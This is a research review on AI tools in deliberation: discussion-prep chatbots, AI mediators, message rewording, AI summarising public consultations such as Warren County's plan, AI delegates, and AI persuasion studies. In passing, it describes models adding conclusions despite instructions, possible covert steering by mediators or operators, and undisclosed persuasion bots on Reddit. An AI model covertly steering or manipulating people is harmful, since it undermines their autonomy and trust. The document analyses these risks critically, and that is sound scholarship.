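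The researchers rated the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which covers, among other things, whether people give reasons, respect opposing arguments and look for common ground. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, which means about 62 per cent of them did better than the median video group. Answering the questions alone made no detectable difference.

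The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed. The researchers had tried to include a supporter and an opponent in every group, but 88 groups had no opposing views, and the chatbot barely changed the quality of their discussions.

The same AI model that powered the chatbot also did the scoring, so it might have given higher scores to the kind of argument it had encouraged people to make. A second model's scores correlated closely with the first's across groups, and human ratings of 108 messages also agreed fairly well. But that sample is too small to confirm the improvement. Confirming it would require people to score whole discussions without knowing who had used the chatbot.

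The chatbot affected when people changed their views more than how much they changed them. Before the discussion, about 14 per cent of those who used it switched between supporting, opposing and being neutral, compared with 6 per cent of those who watched the video. The video groups then changed their views more during the discussion. By the end, views in all conditions had shifted by about the same amount, and the researchers found no difference in the direction of the shift.

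They take this as a sign that the chatbot didn't systematically steer people, which seems reasonable for these three policies. They also warn that even a carefully neutral chatbot could steer people unintentionally, and call for open instructions and further audits.

A live facilitator has more authority than a chatbot that people use before the discussion. The chatbot can't turn one member's proposal into an anchor for the group, because it hasn't heard the others' proposals, and it can't decide that the group has reached agreement. People can also challenge its suggestions once the discussion starts. *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (2026) similarly distinguishes an AI that works in the background from one that hosts the session, and warns that people need a clear way to overrule a host.

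But preparation happens in private, so other members can't see or correct a misleading question. They could at least question a biased summary in the group chat. If the same chatbot prepares everyone, it may give them all the same bias, and they could easily mistake their similar views for independent agreement.

The discussion that follows may not correct the problem. When everyone in a group already leaned the same way, talking made their views more extreme in every condition, including the one without AI. All three members of each group had the same preparation, so the experiment can't show how a bias would spread if only some members had used the chatbot. Preparing only one member of each group would test whether that person's views influence the others.

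## Can an AI calm a dispute between two people?

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested an AI mediator in a quarrel, where people have more reason to be angry than groups choosing between charities or cities. In the role-play, a buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller says the buyer misread the listing and refuses a refund. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund, the two reviews and whether either will apologise.

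The researchers recruited 164 people online to play the seller. Of these, 59 had no mediator, 50 had a human one and 55 had an AI. The buyer was always the language model GPT-4o. In earlier runs of the scenario, talks usually failed when the seller responded angrily to an angry buyer, and many human buyers never got angry. After eight messages, either side could propose a final deal or walk away. Sellers could earn up to $3 extra for a good deal but nothing for walking away.

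Earlier work tested parts of the mediator's job without a live dispute. *LLMediator* (2023) describes a prototype that suggested calmer versions of inflammatory messages and drafted messages for human mediators. In *Robots in the Middle*, Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) gave language models 50 invented disputes, and the models outperformed human annotators at choosing how to intervene and what to write. Because the disputes were invented, the study could not show how people in a real dispute would react to the models' messages.

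### When the AI spoke

After every message from the buyer or seller, a small language model read the conversation and rated the need for a mediator from 1 to 10. Its instructions listed reasons to step in, such as personal attacks, deadlock, misunderstandings or a request for help. If the score was above 7, a larger model wrote the mediator's message, with instructions to stay neutral and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement.

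Human mediators worked from the same list of reasons as the AI, and both could see how much each side cared about each issue. The AI spoke about seven times per dispute and the humans about six.

### How a quarrel can contain a trade

Before the talks, each seller divided 100 points among the issues to show what mattered most. A side's score for a deal was

the sum over all issues of (its weight for the issue × how far it got its way),

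where getting its way counts as 1, losing as 0 and a partial refund as 0.5. Both sides scored 0 if the talks failed. Hale and Gratch measured joint gains by adding the two scores together.

A simpler example, with invented weights, is a dispute over only the refund and the reviews. The buyer puts 60 points on getting a refund, 30 on removing the seller's review and 10 on keeping her own. The seller puts 20 on refusing the refund, 70 on removing the buyer's review and 10 on keeping his own.

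| Deal | Buyer | Seller | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial refund, both reviews stay | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Partial refund, both reviews removed | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Full refund, both reviews removed | 90 | 70 | 160 |

Splitting the refund and leaving the reviews alone looks fair but wastes most of what the two could gain. The seller cares much more about his reputation than about the money, so he does far better by refunding everything in return for a clean record. If he gave each issue the same weight as the buyer does, every deal would be worth 100 points in total, and they could only argue over how to split them.

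The researchers call the room for such trades "integrative potential". If *bᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the buyer's and seller's weights for issue *i*, it equals

1 − (Σ *bᵢsᵢ*) / (√Σ*bᵢ*² × √Σ*sᵢ*²).

The potential is 0 when the two sides have the same priorities and 1 when they care about entirely different things. In the example it is 0.56. The AI buyer's weights never changed, with 57 of its 100 points on the refund, so the potential depended on the seller's weights. It would have been only about 0.08 for a seller with exactly the average weights, but sellers varied widely.

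### Calmer messages, but no clear rise in agreements

The firmest result is that sellers expressed less negative emotion just after the AI mediator spoke than just before. Another language model scored the emotions in each message, and the combined score for anger, fear and sadness fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p < 0.01). The score didn't change significantly with human mediators or without a mediator, and the difference between the conditions was significant (p = 0.01).

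Tempers often cool a little after a heated moment even if no one intervenes, so the researchers had the small model mark where it would have stepped in during the disputes that had no mediator. This is a good control for the AI but is less fair to the human mediators, because they chose their own moments to step in.

The emotion scores are less reliable. People's ratings of 50 of the sellers' messages correlated moderately with the model's for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for fear (0.03). Yet fear contributed about as much to the result as anger, and neither was significant alone (p = 0.07 for each). Positive emotion also rose after the AI's messages, but not significantly more than in the other conditions (p = 0.11).

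Calmer messages didn't clearly make people less likely to abandon the talks. The buyer or seller walked away from 47.3 per cent of disputes with the AI, 58 per cent with a human mediator and 54.2 per cent with no mediator, but these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53).

The evidence on joint gains is marginal. The AI's advantage over human mediators grew as the integrative potential rose. This trend was significant for the seller's points (p = 0.04) but not for the buyer's (p = 0.16), and it fell just short of significance for the two combined (p = 0.056). The analysis left out disputes without a mediator, so it can't show that the AI got people better deals than they would have reached alone.

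If the advantage is real, the AI's proposals may explain it better than its soothing manner. The AI suggested a trade in 38 per cent of its opportunities, while the human mediators did so in 7 per cent of theirs. One human mediator told the parties that both would have to compromise, while the AI proposed specific deals, such as returning the jersey for a full refund with both reviews updated. Hale and Gratch think calmer people may also look harder for trades. Testing a mediator that calmed people without proposing anything would help separate the two explanations.

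### An AI buyer and untrained mediators

The sellers may have been dealing with an unusually hostile buyer. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) had pairs of language models act out the same jersey dispute and compared them with 248 pairs of people. All four models expressed more anger than the people did, and with less variety. The study didn't test GPT-4o, but about half of Hale and Gratch's talks failed, compared with about one in five in the original collection of these disputes. An AI buyer might also accept another language model's proposals more readily than an angry person would. Until someone repeats Hale and Gratch's experiment with two people, it mainly shows that an AI can calm one side of a dispute.

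The human mediators were online workers with a page of instructions, so the AI has outperformed only novices. Sellers learned only in the debrief that the buyer, and in some cases the mediator, was a machine. They could ignore the mediator's proposals or walk away, but they couldn't dismiss the mediator. The researchers chose its goal, an agreement that benefited both sides.

### Helping the sender find other words

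An AI can also stay out of the argument and help one person phrase what she wants to say. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested this in October 2022 with 1,574 people in the United States. The study paired supporters of stricter gun laws with people who didn't want stricter laws. In some pairs, one person had help from GPT-3, an early large language model. At every other turn, the program held back her message and offered three rewordings. One restated her partner's point, one acknowledged that his view was legitimate, and one was more polite. She could send a rewording, edit it first, or keep her own version. People accepted a rewording two-thirds of the time.

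The main benefit went to the partner. In conversations that included at least one offer of rewordings, partners rated how heard and respected they felt 4 percentage points higher than in similar chats without the AI. Their willingness to respect political opponents in general was 2.5 points higher, or about 6 points in full-length chats. The larger figure is less certain because only 44 per cent of participants were in chats that lasted the intended length, and it is reliable only if the rewordings didn't affect who stayed.

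People who received the suggestions also became more respectful of opponents, but they didn't enjoy the conversation more. Neither side changed its views on guns more than people who chatted without the AI. The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

Later experiments suggest that the result depends heavily on the AI's goal. In *Relational AI* (Claggett, Kraut and Shirado, 2025), 482 people chatted with a partner who either shared their views or didn't, then played a cooperation game, identified as a prisoner's dilemma in *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI* (Shirado, 2025). AI suggestions tailored to the sender's views and style widened the gap in cooperation between like-minded and opposing pairs. Suggestions that also took the partner into account raised cooperation in opposing pairs to the level of like-minded ones.

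*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) reports a similar contrast among 711 people who discussed politics in small groups and could change groups between rounds. AI suggestions that acknowledged other members' views made conversations more positive, and people sorted themselves less by opinion than in groups without AI (p = 0.004). Suggestions that firmly restated the user's own position didn't reduce this sorting. Simply telling people to be cooperative and look for common ground had no detectable effect either, although the researchers tested that about nine months later, with different people.

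### A mediator that knows what both sides want

A mediator that can see both sides' priorities can find trades they would miss, but it can also favour one side without either noticing. Suppose the mediator in the invented dispute proposes a partial refund with both reviews removed. Both sides do better than under the obvious compromise, so neither has a reason to object. But the buyer gets 30 points less than under the best deal, while the seller gets only 10 more.

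Human mediators also learn things in confidence, and their codes require them to stay impartial. An instruction to be "neutral" is weaker protection, because a model could appear to follow it and still favour whoever writes more fluently. Hale and Gratch's data neither show nor rule out such a bias. The AI's advantage was significant only for sellers, but the researchers didn't test whether it differed between the two sides. They could check by running the same dispute twice with the priorities swapped, to see whether the advantage moved with the priorities.

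Because the AI tends to propose deals, it has more influence than a mediator who only helps people talk. Hale and Gratch connect this tendency with "evaluative" mediation, in which the mediator suggests solutions. Parties who don't know that the mediator has seen their private priorities can't take that into account when they judge its suggestions.

### Anger with a good reason

On Noggle's account, an emotion should suit the situation, so whether calming someone is manipulative depends on why they are angry. If the seller has misunderstood the buyer, clearing up the mistake removes his anger honestly. But if the buyer really did receive the wrong jersey and the seller knows it, soothing her until she gives up would leave her less angry than she ought to be, though both outcomes would count as the same success on the emotion score.

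Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators said they encouraged people to express their emotions freely. Anger often shows the other side how much something matters. A fall in expressed anger is therefore a poor target on its own, though the survey doesn't mean that mediators should let people trade insults.

People can also sound calmer without feeling calmer. In *SpeakSoftly*, Chan, Lan and colleagues (2026) distinguish reappraisal, where someone comes to see the situation differently, from suppression, where they hide what they still feel. In their interviews, people who had tried to stay calm in arguments with a partner described "swallowing grievances". The researchers built a chat program for couples that holds back an aggressive message and suggests how to rephrase it. The sender can skip the advice and has to do any rewriting herself.

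In planned arguments, 31 people reported behaving better with detailed advice than without help, whether the advice was warm or neutral in tone. Only the warm version significantly improved how well they said they understood themselves and their partner. These results fit the distinction between changing one's words and changing one's mind, but they are all self-reported and come from a small group of mostly young people who wanted to improve their relationships. The warm version also rewarded people with a thumbs-up, which could encourage polite wording whatever their reasons for it.

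The researchers left out the most threatening topics, so the experiment can't show what happens when harsh words are deserved. A woman telling a controlling partner to stop reading her messages might get the same advice as someone insulting his girlfriend for no reason.

### Whose words are they?

Suppose a tenant writes to her landlord, "You promised to fix the heating three weeks ago. If it isn't done by Friday, I'm calling the council." An AI suggests, "I know you're busy, but I'd really appreciate it if we could get the heating sorted soon." She is tired of arguing and sends the AI's version. The landlord now thinks she is in no hurry, and she may not realise that she has dropped both her deadline and her threat to call the council.

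Argyle and colleagues found that the rewordings kept to the same topics as the original messages. But comparing topics would not distinguish the tenant's two messages, which are both about heating. The accepted rewordings also contained more hedging and more expressions of agreement than the originals, which could make a position sound weaker even when the topic stays the same.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) raises a similar worry about moral advice, that gentler language might turn criticism into "unwarranted validation". In its experiment with 200 people, the gentler versions still had to state that the reader was in the wrong. A rewording tool could follow the same rule by removing insults but keeping the tenant's complaint, deadline and warning.

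The sender can refuse the AI's suggestions, which gives her some protection, though perhaps less than it seems. In Huq and colleagues' experiment, when people adopted a suggestion, they sent it unchanged 96.3 per cent of the time. The receiver has no say in whether the AI rewords the message. People have always asked friends to look over an angry letter, and a landlord has no right to see a tenant's first draft. But he has an interest in knowing whether the tenant means what the message says, especially if he is about to rely on it.

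Warm messages written by AI can change what people think of each other. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) gave some members of 219 pairs short suggested replies to use while discussing a policy issue. The more of these a person used, the more cooperative her partner thought she was. But partners who suspected her of using them thought less of her, and their suspicions were only weakly related to whether she had actually used them. Someone who writes politely without AI could therefore be judged badly because her messages sound machine-written.

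Telling the reader that AI helped write a message may do little harm in a business exchange. In *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues (2025) had 1,637 people play games where one player wrote a message to persuade another to trust them with money. Help from AI made little difference to trust, whether or not the reader knew about it.

Readers may care more about who wrote a message when it offers sympathy. In *The illusion of empathy* (2025), readers' average rating of a message's authenticity fell from 3.78 to 2.08 when they learned that an AI had written it. The rating fell almost as far when they learned that the writer was a stranger, and rose when the writer was a friend. Readers seem to have wanted sympathy from someone who cared about them, and a person in a quarrel may want the same from an apology.

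Purcell and colleagues note that current disclosure rules don't seem to cover messages people write with AI help. For now, the sender usually decides whether the receiver finds out that AI was used.

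## What happens when AI helps run public consultations?

A county writes its 25-year plan only once, so it can't compare the same consultation with and without AI, as an experimenter can with a discussion. Authorities are using AI in consultations anyway. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) note in *DOCKET* that at least seven US federal agencies report using it to help analyse public comments on proposed regulations. These systems process input from far more people than the mediators in the experiments did, and their output goes to officials who can change a policy or do nothing.

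### How Polis finds agreement

Polis is an open-source website where people discuss a public question by writing short statements and voting on one another's. It relies on fairly simple statistics to find out where they agree:

1. Nobody votes on everything, so the software estimates the missing votes.
2. It places each person on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together.
3. It gathers nearby people into groups, using an old method called k-means clustering.
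4. It ranks the statements by how widely the groups agree with them.

For the ranking, the software works out a score for each group and multiplies the scores together. As The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains, each group's score is

(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2).

The added numbers set the score at one half before anyone has voted and keep a handful of votes from having too much influence. Suppose 200 people fall into two groups, one of 150 and one of 50, and all vote on two statements.

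| | Agree in larger group | Agree in smaller group | Agree overall | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 145 of 150 | 5 of 50 | 75% | 146/152 × 6/52 = 0.11 |
| Statement B | 100 of 150 | 33 of 50 | 66.5% | 101/152 × 34/52 = 0.43 |

Statement A is more popular, but Polis ranks B far higher. The non-profit behind Polis designed the score to counter the "tyranny of the majority", so even a small group has something close to a veto. This helps a minority that usually loses votes, but it could also help a few dozen campaigners who agree to vote alike, if the software treats them as a group.

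Polis multiplies a statement's approval rates across groups, while Remesh, a commercial platform, uses only the approval rate in the group that likes the statement least. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two rules can rank statements differently. Suppose 100 people are split into groups of 70 and 30, and two statements each have 60 supporters. The first has the support of 60 per cent of each group, so Polis scores it 0.36. The second has the support of everyone in the smaller group but only 30 people in the larger one, so Polis scores it 0.43. Polis therefore ranks the second statement higher even though most of the larger group doesn't support it, while Remesh ranks the first higher.

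Both rules depend on how the groups are drawn, and The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* accepts that there is no one "right way" to do this. Blair and colleagues object to relying on a single set of groups. Suppose the main division in a town is over growth, and each side has three tenants for every landlord. If every tenant supports rent control and every landlord opposes it, the proposal has 75 per cent support on both sides and looks like common ground. Blair and colleagues would instead split people by their votes on each of the other statements in turn and average the results. In their tests on real data, missing votes affected these scores much less than they affected Polis's.

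### A county plans for 2050

Polis is well known for its use in vTaiwan, a public consultation project in Taiwan. Blair and colleagues credit it with informing national ridesharing policy, though nobody can know what Taiwan would have decided without it.

The same problem applies to a much larger consultation in Warren County, Kentucky. The county, which includes Bowling Green, is expected to grow from about 150,000 people to 233,000 by 2050. PBS reported that the county's elected leader, Doug Gorman, had already brought together around 100 community leaders to plan for this growth when Jigsaw, a technology incubator at Google, approached him. For about a month in early 2025, anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county could use a website to say what they wanted to see there over the next 25 years. According to Government Technology, 7,890 people cast more than a million votes.

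Residents voted on the ideas through Polis. After voting closed, Sensemaker, a Jigsaw tool built on Google's Gemini models, sorted the 3,940 ideas into 12 topics and about 70 subtopics and produced a public report. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* reports that this took minutes, and that more than half the ideas won agreement from at least 80 per cent of those who voted on them. Popular ideas included protecting historic buildings and providing more specialist medical care so that people wouldn't have to drive to Nashville.

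This is encouraging, but it is easy to support more medical care when the question of who will pay for it hasn't come up. The average participant also voted on only about 130 ideas, roughly 3 per cent of the total, so the opinion groups depend heavily on estimated votes. The whole county was invited, and turnout was closer to one in twenty residents than the one in ten that Apolitical reports, which is a share of Bowling Green's population alone. Participants also chose to take part rather than being selected.

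The residents' ideas then went to eight groups of volunteers, who combined them with their own proposals. InnoEngine, the consultancy that had worked with Jigsaw on the website, merged the groups' recommendations into nine priorities. The county's governing body received them in April 2026. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) includes better access to healthcare and the preservation of historic areas, both close to ideas that residents liked. It also includes a larger convention centre, an indoor sports complex and a coordinated effort to tell the area's story, which it lists first. The county has asked the federal government for money to redevelop its riverfront, which Gorman says emerged as a clear priority.

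No comparable county wrote a plan without the tool, and the volunteers were meeting before the website opened, so it's hard to tell which priorities came from the public. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports a survey in which 83 per cent of residents believed the AI's report would lead to a better plan. The figure measures their confidence in the exercise, and it comes from the company that sells the AI. Google also had an interest in the project because it was Sensemaker's first large-scale use in a live public consultation.

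A national project called "We the People" has since tried to avoid relying on volunteers. Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute launched it in September 2025 with about 2,500 people, five from each congressional district. *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, ‘We the People’ project*, from WNKY, reports that the Kentucky project inspired them. In PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide*, the pollster Scott Rasmussen says participants were chosen at random and the whole sample was checked to make sure it matched the country on age, race, party and other characteristics. People can still decline an invitation, but an organised group would find it much harder to flood a random sample.

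### Peacebuilders in wartime

From April to July 2024, Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used AI to look for common ground during the war in Gaza. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues ran the process with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations, and describe it in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025). Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues. About 120 people then took part in a joint one.

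Participants answered questions anonymously on Remesh and voted on one another's answers. Software picked out the answers with support across the groups, and a GPT-4 model condensed them into a short list of statements. Language experts compared the statements with the original answers, and representatives of all sides revised the statements until they judged them fair. Everyone then voted on the final statements, and the organisers counted those votes without AI. They reported the lowest level of agreement in any group, so a side with more participants had no advantage.

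The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90 per cent agreement on every side. All sides ranked "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first. Five messages to people in the region had at least 84 per cent agreement. The Alliance turned the demands into a joint letter for its advocacy work, but no government had promised to respond to it.

Konya and colleagues call this a case study and say they had little opportunity for controlled experiments. The participants were already peacebuilders, so their high agreement is weak evidence about Israelis and Palestinians in general. The AI's clearest contribution was speed. Drafting such statements by negotiation can take months, and the model cut that to a few hours, which left time for several rounds of dialogue.

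Some of the most useful work still came from people talking, because they could draw a distinction that ranking statements by approval could not. The Israeli Jewish participants had listed justifying the attack of 7 October 2023 as something they wouldn't accept from the other side. When a small group of Israelis and Palestinians reviewed this, some worried that it would stop people from discussing why the attack happened. The group agreed that "justification" meant claiming the attack was morally right, and that people could still explain its causes.

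Konya and colleagues also warn that ranking by agreement favours bland statements. A lower score can be worth accepting. For example, in their own results, the message calling for an end to occupation and settlement expansion had the lowest agreement of the five, at 84 per cent, yet participants ranked it second.

### How accurate are the summaries?

Researchers can compare an AI's reading of consultation responses with a person's, though they can't rerun the consultation itself. The Scottish Government made this comparison while considering how to regulate cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. It received responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to its *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. According to National Technology News' *Scottish government trials AI tool in live consultation*, a UK government tool called Consult suggested themes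 for six open questions, officials corrected the themes, and the tool sorted the responses into them. The Scottish Government later revised its proposals, and a Bill followed.

Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* gives the tool an F1 score of 0.76, where 1 means its labels match the human reviewers' exactly. If the tool and the reviewers each assigned 100 labels, 76 would match. The mismatches had a negligible effect on the themes' ranking, as one would expect for large themes. A theme with 500 mentions will stay ahead of one with 200 even if the tool mislabels dozens of responses.

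A count of themes could miss one with only three mentions, and that theme might be the one that matters. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), by a consultation adviser, says that one person's insight is often enough to swing an argument. Officials may also borrow an individual's exact words, which a count of themes would lose. Spangher and colleagues matched comments with provisions that American agencies had added to their final rules, and found that the agencies had directly adopted the commenter's wording in 26 per cent of these cases.

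Language models find it harder to identify the themes in public comments than to tell supporters from opponents. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on an American proposal about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. Every model was more than 90 per cent accurate at identifying whether people supported the proposal. But when the models chose their own themes, all four agreed on both the position and the theme for only 1.4 per cent of comments. When they had to use an expert's list of 17 categories, that figure rose to only 29.9 per cent.

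Many comments make several points, so two models can label the same comment differently without either being wrong. For example, a convenience store worker complained that strict stocking rules would leave food to spoil. One model filed this under wasted inventory and another under the burden on small shops. The first label might lead an official to relax the rules for perishable food, and the second might lead them to exempt small shops. A department that used only one model would see only one of these labels and could miss the other option.

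Models also add things that people didn't write. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), researchers had four models rewrite citizens' contributions more clearly, and examined 100 rewrites that human annotators had corrected. In 72 per cent of the errors, the model had added analysis or a conclusion, despite instructions not to. For example, a model might turn a comment that the last bus leaves at six into a call for more spending on public transport. Invented conclusions are hard to spot in a summary because they usually sound reasonable. The 72 per cent figure doesn't show how often models make mistakes, because the sample contained only rewrites that needed correcting.

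*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that every model it tested tended to neglect minority opinions, though the effect was modest. On a scale from 0 to 1, summaries scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs, and about 0.02 lower on how AI is changing life, at representing people who thought their own view was unusual. When the researchers instead used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen opinions showed almost no gap, so the smaller size of the minority groups doesn't explain the result. The scores came from a model trained on people's ratings, and they agreed only moderately with those of human judges (a correlation of about 0.48).

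### Who controls the process?

Whoever runs a consultation can influence it before any AI reads a response. Polis organisers can write the first statements, which affect both what people discuss and how Polis groups them. If ten of the opening statements are about growth and one is about schools, people's votes on growth will largely determine which group they are put in. Averaging over every statement, as Blair and colleagues suggest, wouldn't solve this, because ten similar statements would still count ten times.

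Removing a statement has a similar effect. A moderator can protect the discussion by deleting an abusive comment, but deleting an awkward complaint also removes the votes showing who shared it. Participants can't easily tell which has happened. In the peacebuilding project, both Israelis and Palestinians reviewed the questions, statements and final results. This protected each side from the other but gave the reviewers a lot of power, because participants could vote only on statements the reviewers had approved.

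The final vote still gave the peacebuilders a say over the AI's wording. In Warren County, Sensemaker wrote its report after the voting ended, so residents had approved one another's ideas but not the report's description of them. Some newer tools let people check a summary before they leave. The Consultation Guru article describes Dembrane, a Dutch product that records small-group conversations, analyses them on the spot and lets the groups challenge its interpretation. This should catch many mistakes about what people meant, but it can't add the views of people who didn't attend.

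Authorities also differ in how freely they can ignore the result. American courts require federal agencies to respond to significant comments on a proposed rule, even if only to reject them. If an AI buries a significant comment, the agency may breach that duty, and the commenter has grounds to complain. Warren County's residents had no promise of an individual answer. Even an open, accurately summarised consultation can give people very little influence.

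### Sending an AI instead

Some designers want to save people even the time it takes to read and vote. On *Habermolt*, a public website launched by researchers, an AI delegate interviews its user, keeps notes on her views and joins discussions for her. It can join them on a schedule, without asking her each time. The delegates write opinions, propose group statements and rank them, and the site picks a winner using the Habermas Machine's voting method. As of the May 2026 report, 159 delegates had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

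The delegates' opinions tended to sound alike. On a similarity scale where 1 means practically the same, pairs of opinions from the same discussion averaged 0.745 when delegates wrote them on their own and 0.649 when delegates first interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 delegates began with the same four words. Giving a delegate more notes about its user didn't make its opinions more distinctive.

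Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and people who make time for an interview may have more unusual views to begin with. But the result fits what Spangher and colleagues found when they asked language models to comment on proposed regulations. Only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' feedback matched points that real people had made, and it lacked their citations and personal experience. For most models, the feedback agreed most with government commenters and least with labour unions. Instructing the models to write as a particular kind of person didn't remove the skew. If delegates fill the gaps in their notes with a model's usual opinions, a consultation could report thousands of participants when most of the views it collected were the model's.

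Users can edit or withdraw anything their delegate writes, and a weekly email shows them something it has done. Of 91 users whose delegates had submitted an opinion through the site, only eight had revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. When a user does make a change, there is no way to tell from the site whether the delegate misrepresented her or she changed her mind.

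People who don't take part also miss the chance to change their minds. A resident who votes on 130 of her neighbours' ideas learns something about them and may come across a problem she had never considered, even if the county ignores her. *Habermolt* acknowledges that most of this now happens among the delegates, if it happens at all. The authority also learns less about how much people care. A thousand people who spend an evening opposing a new road show that it matters to them, which the authority can't infer from a thousand delegates whose users once answered some questions.

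A related weakness is that the winning statements seem hard to act on. Two AI judges compared ten methods and rated the statements from *Habermolt*'s own method the most representative, but gave them only about 2 out of 5 for how easily someone could act on them. A model that simply read all the opinions and was told to be specific scored between 3 and 4 on that measure, though one judge found its statements much less representative. The judges used each delegate's notes and opinion to estimate what it would accept, so no user had confirmed that any of the statements represented her.

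Mistakes are also hard to undo. If a user corrects her delegate's notes, the delegate will use the new version in future discussions, but everything it has already said for her stays until she finds and edits it. The site could ask her to approve each opinion before it counts. That would prevent many of these mistakes, but she would have to do some of the reading the delegate was supposed to spare her.

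## Could an operator use a mediator to push its own goal?

The drilling company that paid for Sam's messages could take a more respectable approach and offer the village a free facilitator to help the households choose between a well, a pump and a tank. The facilitator would have no vote and might never write anything false, but the company would profit only if the households chose the well.

### How persuasive is AI?

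*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, that compared AI with people who persuade for sport or for a living. The experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy, such as keeping the monarchy, from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The table shows how much more each kind of human persuader shifted people's ratings than the neutral chat did, and how much more the AI persuader shifted them than the humans did.

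| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The conditions favoured the debaters, four of whom were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. In coaching sessions, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but they didn't improve significantly.

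The AI's main advantage seems to be supplying more information, faster. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. This doesn't prove that making fewer claims removed the lead, because the AI's replies were also shorter and slower. But people rated the restricted AI much lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, and only somewhat lower for how enjoyable it was.

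In a comment quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, the psychologist Tom Stafford argues that if facts persuade people, that is "good news for human reasonableness". He has a point, but 37 facts that all favour one side can leave someone with a worse understanding of an issue than ten facts from both sides. Few people could check so many claims during a short chat, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that while some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, others were far less accurate.

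Much of the change, whether caused by a person or an AI, had also faded when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026. That would matter to a political party hoping to win supporters for years, but it matters less to the drilling company, which only needs the effect to last until the village votes.

### A charity appeal

The fourth experiment compared an AI's fundraising with that of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After talking with a canvasser or the AI, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.4 pence and the AI by 17.2 pence, nearly three times as much. That ratio is rough because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to about 13 pence, but the AI's lead of 10.8 pence is fairly secure.

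This case is hard to judge because the result looks like a success for cooperation. An AI persuaded people to give up money so that others would gain, as people do in a public goods game. Whether the AI manipulated them depends on several other facts.

Whether the AI's claims were true matters most. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. If it wrongly said that 50 pence buys a vaccine, the donor acted on a false belief. Noggle would count that as manipulation if the AI was trying to create the false belief. The paper's main text gives no accuracy figure for these conversations.

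People's reasons for giving also matter. Someone who gave because of the vaccine has less to complain about than someone who gave to escape guilt. Donors rated the AI above the canvassers for the facts it gave, but also for helping them plan when and how to give, leading them from small commitments to larger ones, and making them expect to regret refusing. Of these, its instructions mentioned only the facts. We can't tell from these ratings which of them made people give.

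Other facts count in the AI's favour. People could keep the whole pound, and they could end the chat after the second turn. They presumably realised they were hearing a charity appeal, even if they didn't know a machine was making it. At the follow-up, typically four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another pound. The earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they donated, which doesn't mean that anyone regretted the first gift.

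If the claims were accurate and it was mainly the facts that persuaded people, this was ordinary honest fundraising. Klenk might still object, because the researchers chose the approach after earlier work had shown it was effective. In any case, it wasn't mediation, because the AI had instructions to produce one particular outcome.

### Secret bots on Reddit

A team at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who hadn't agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users. People there state an opinion and ask others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a point called a delta.

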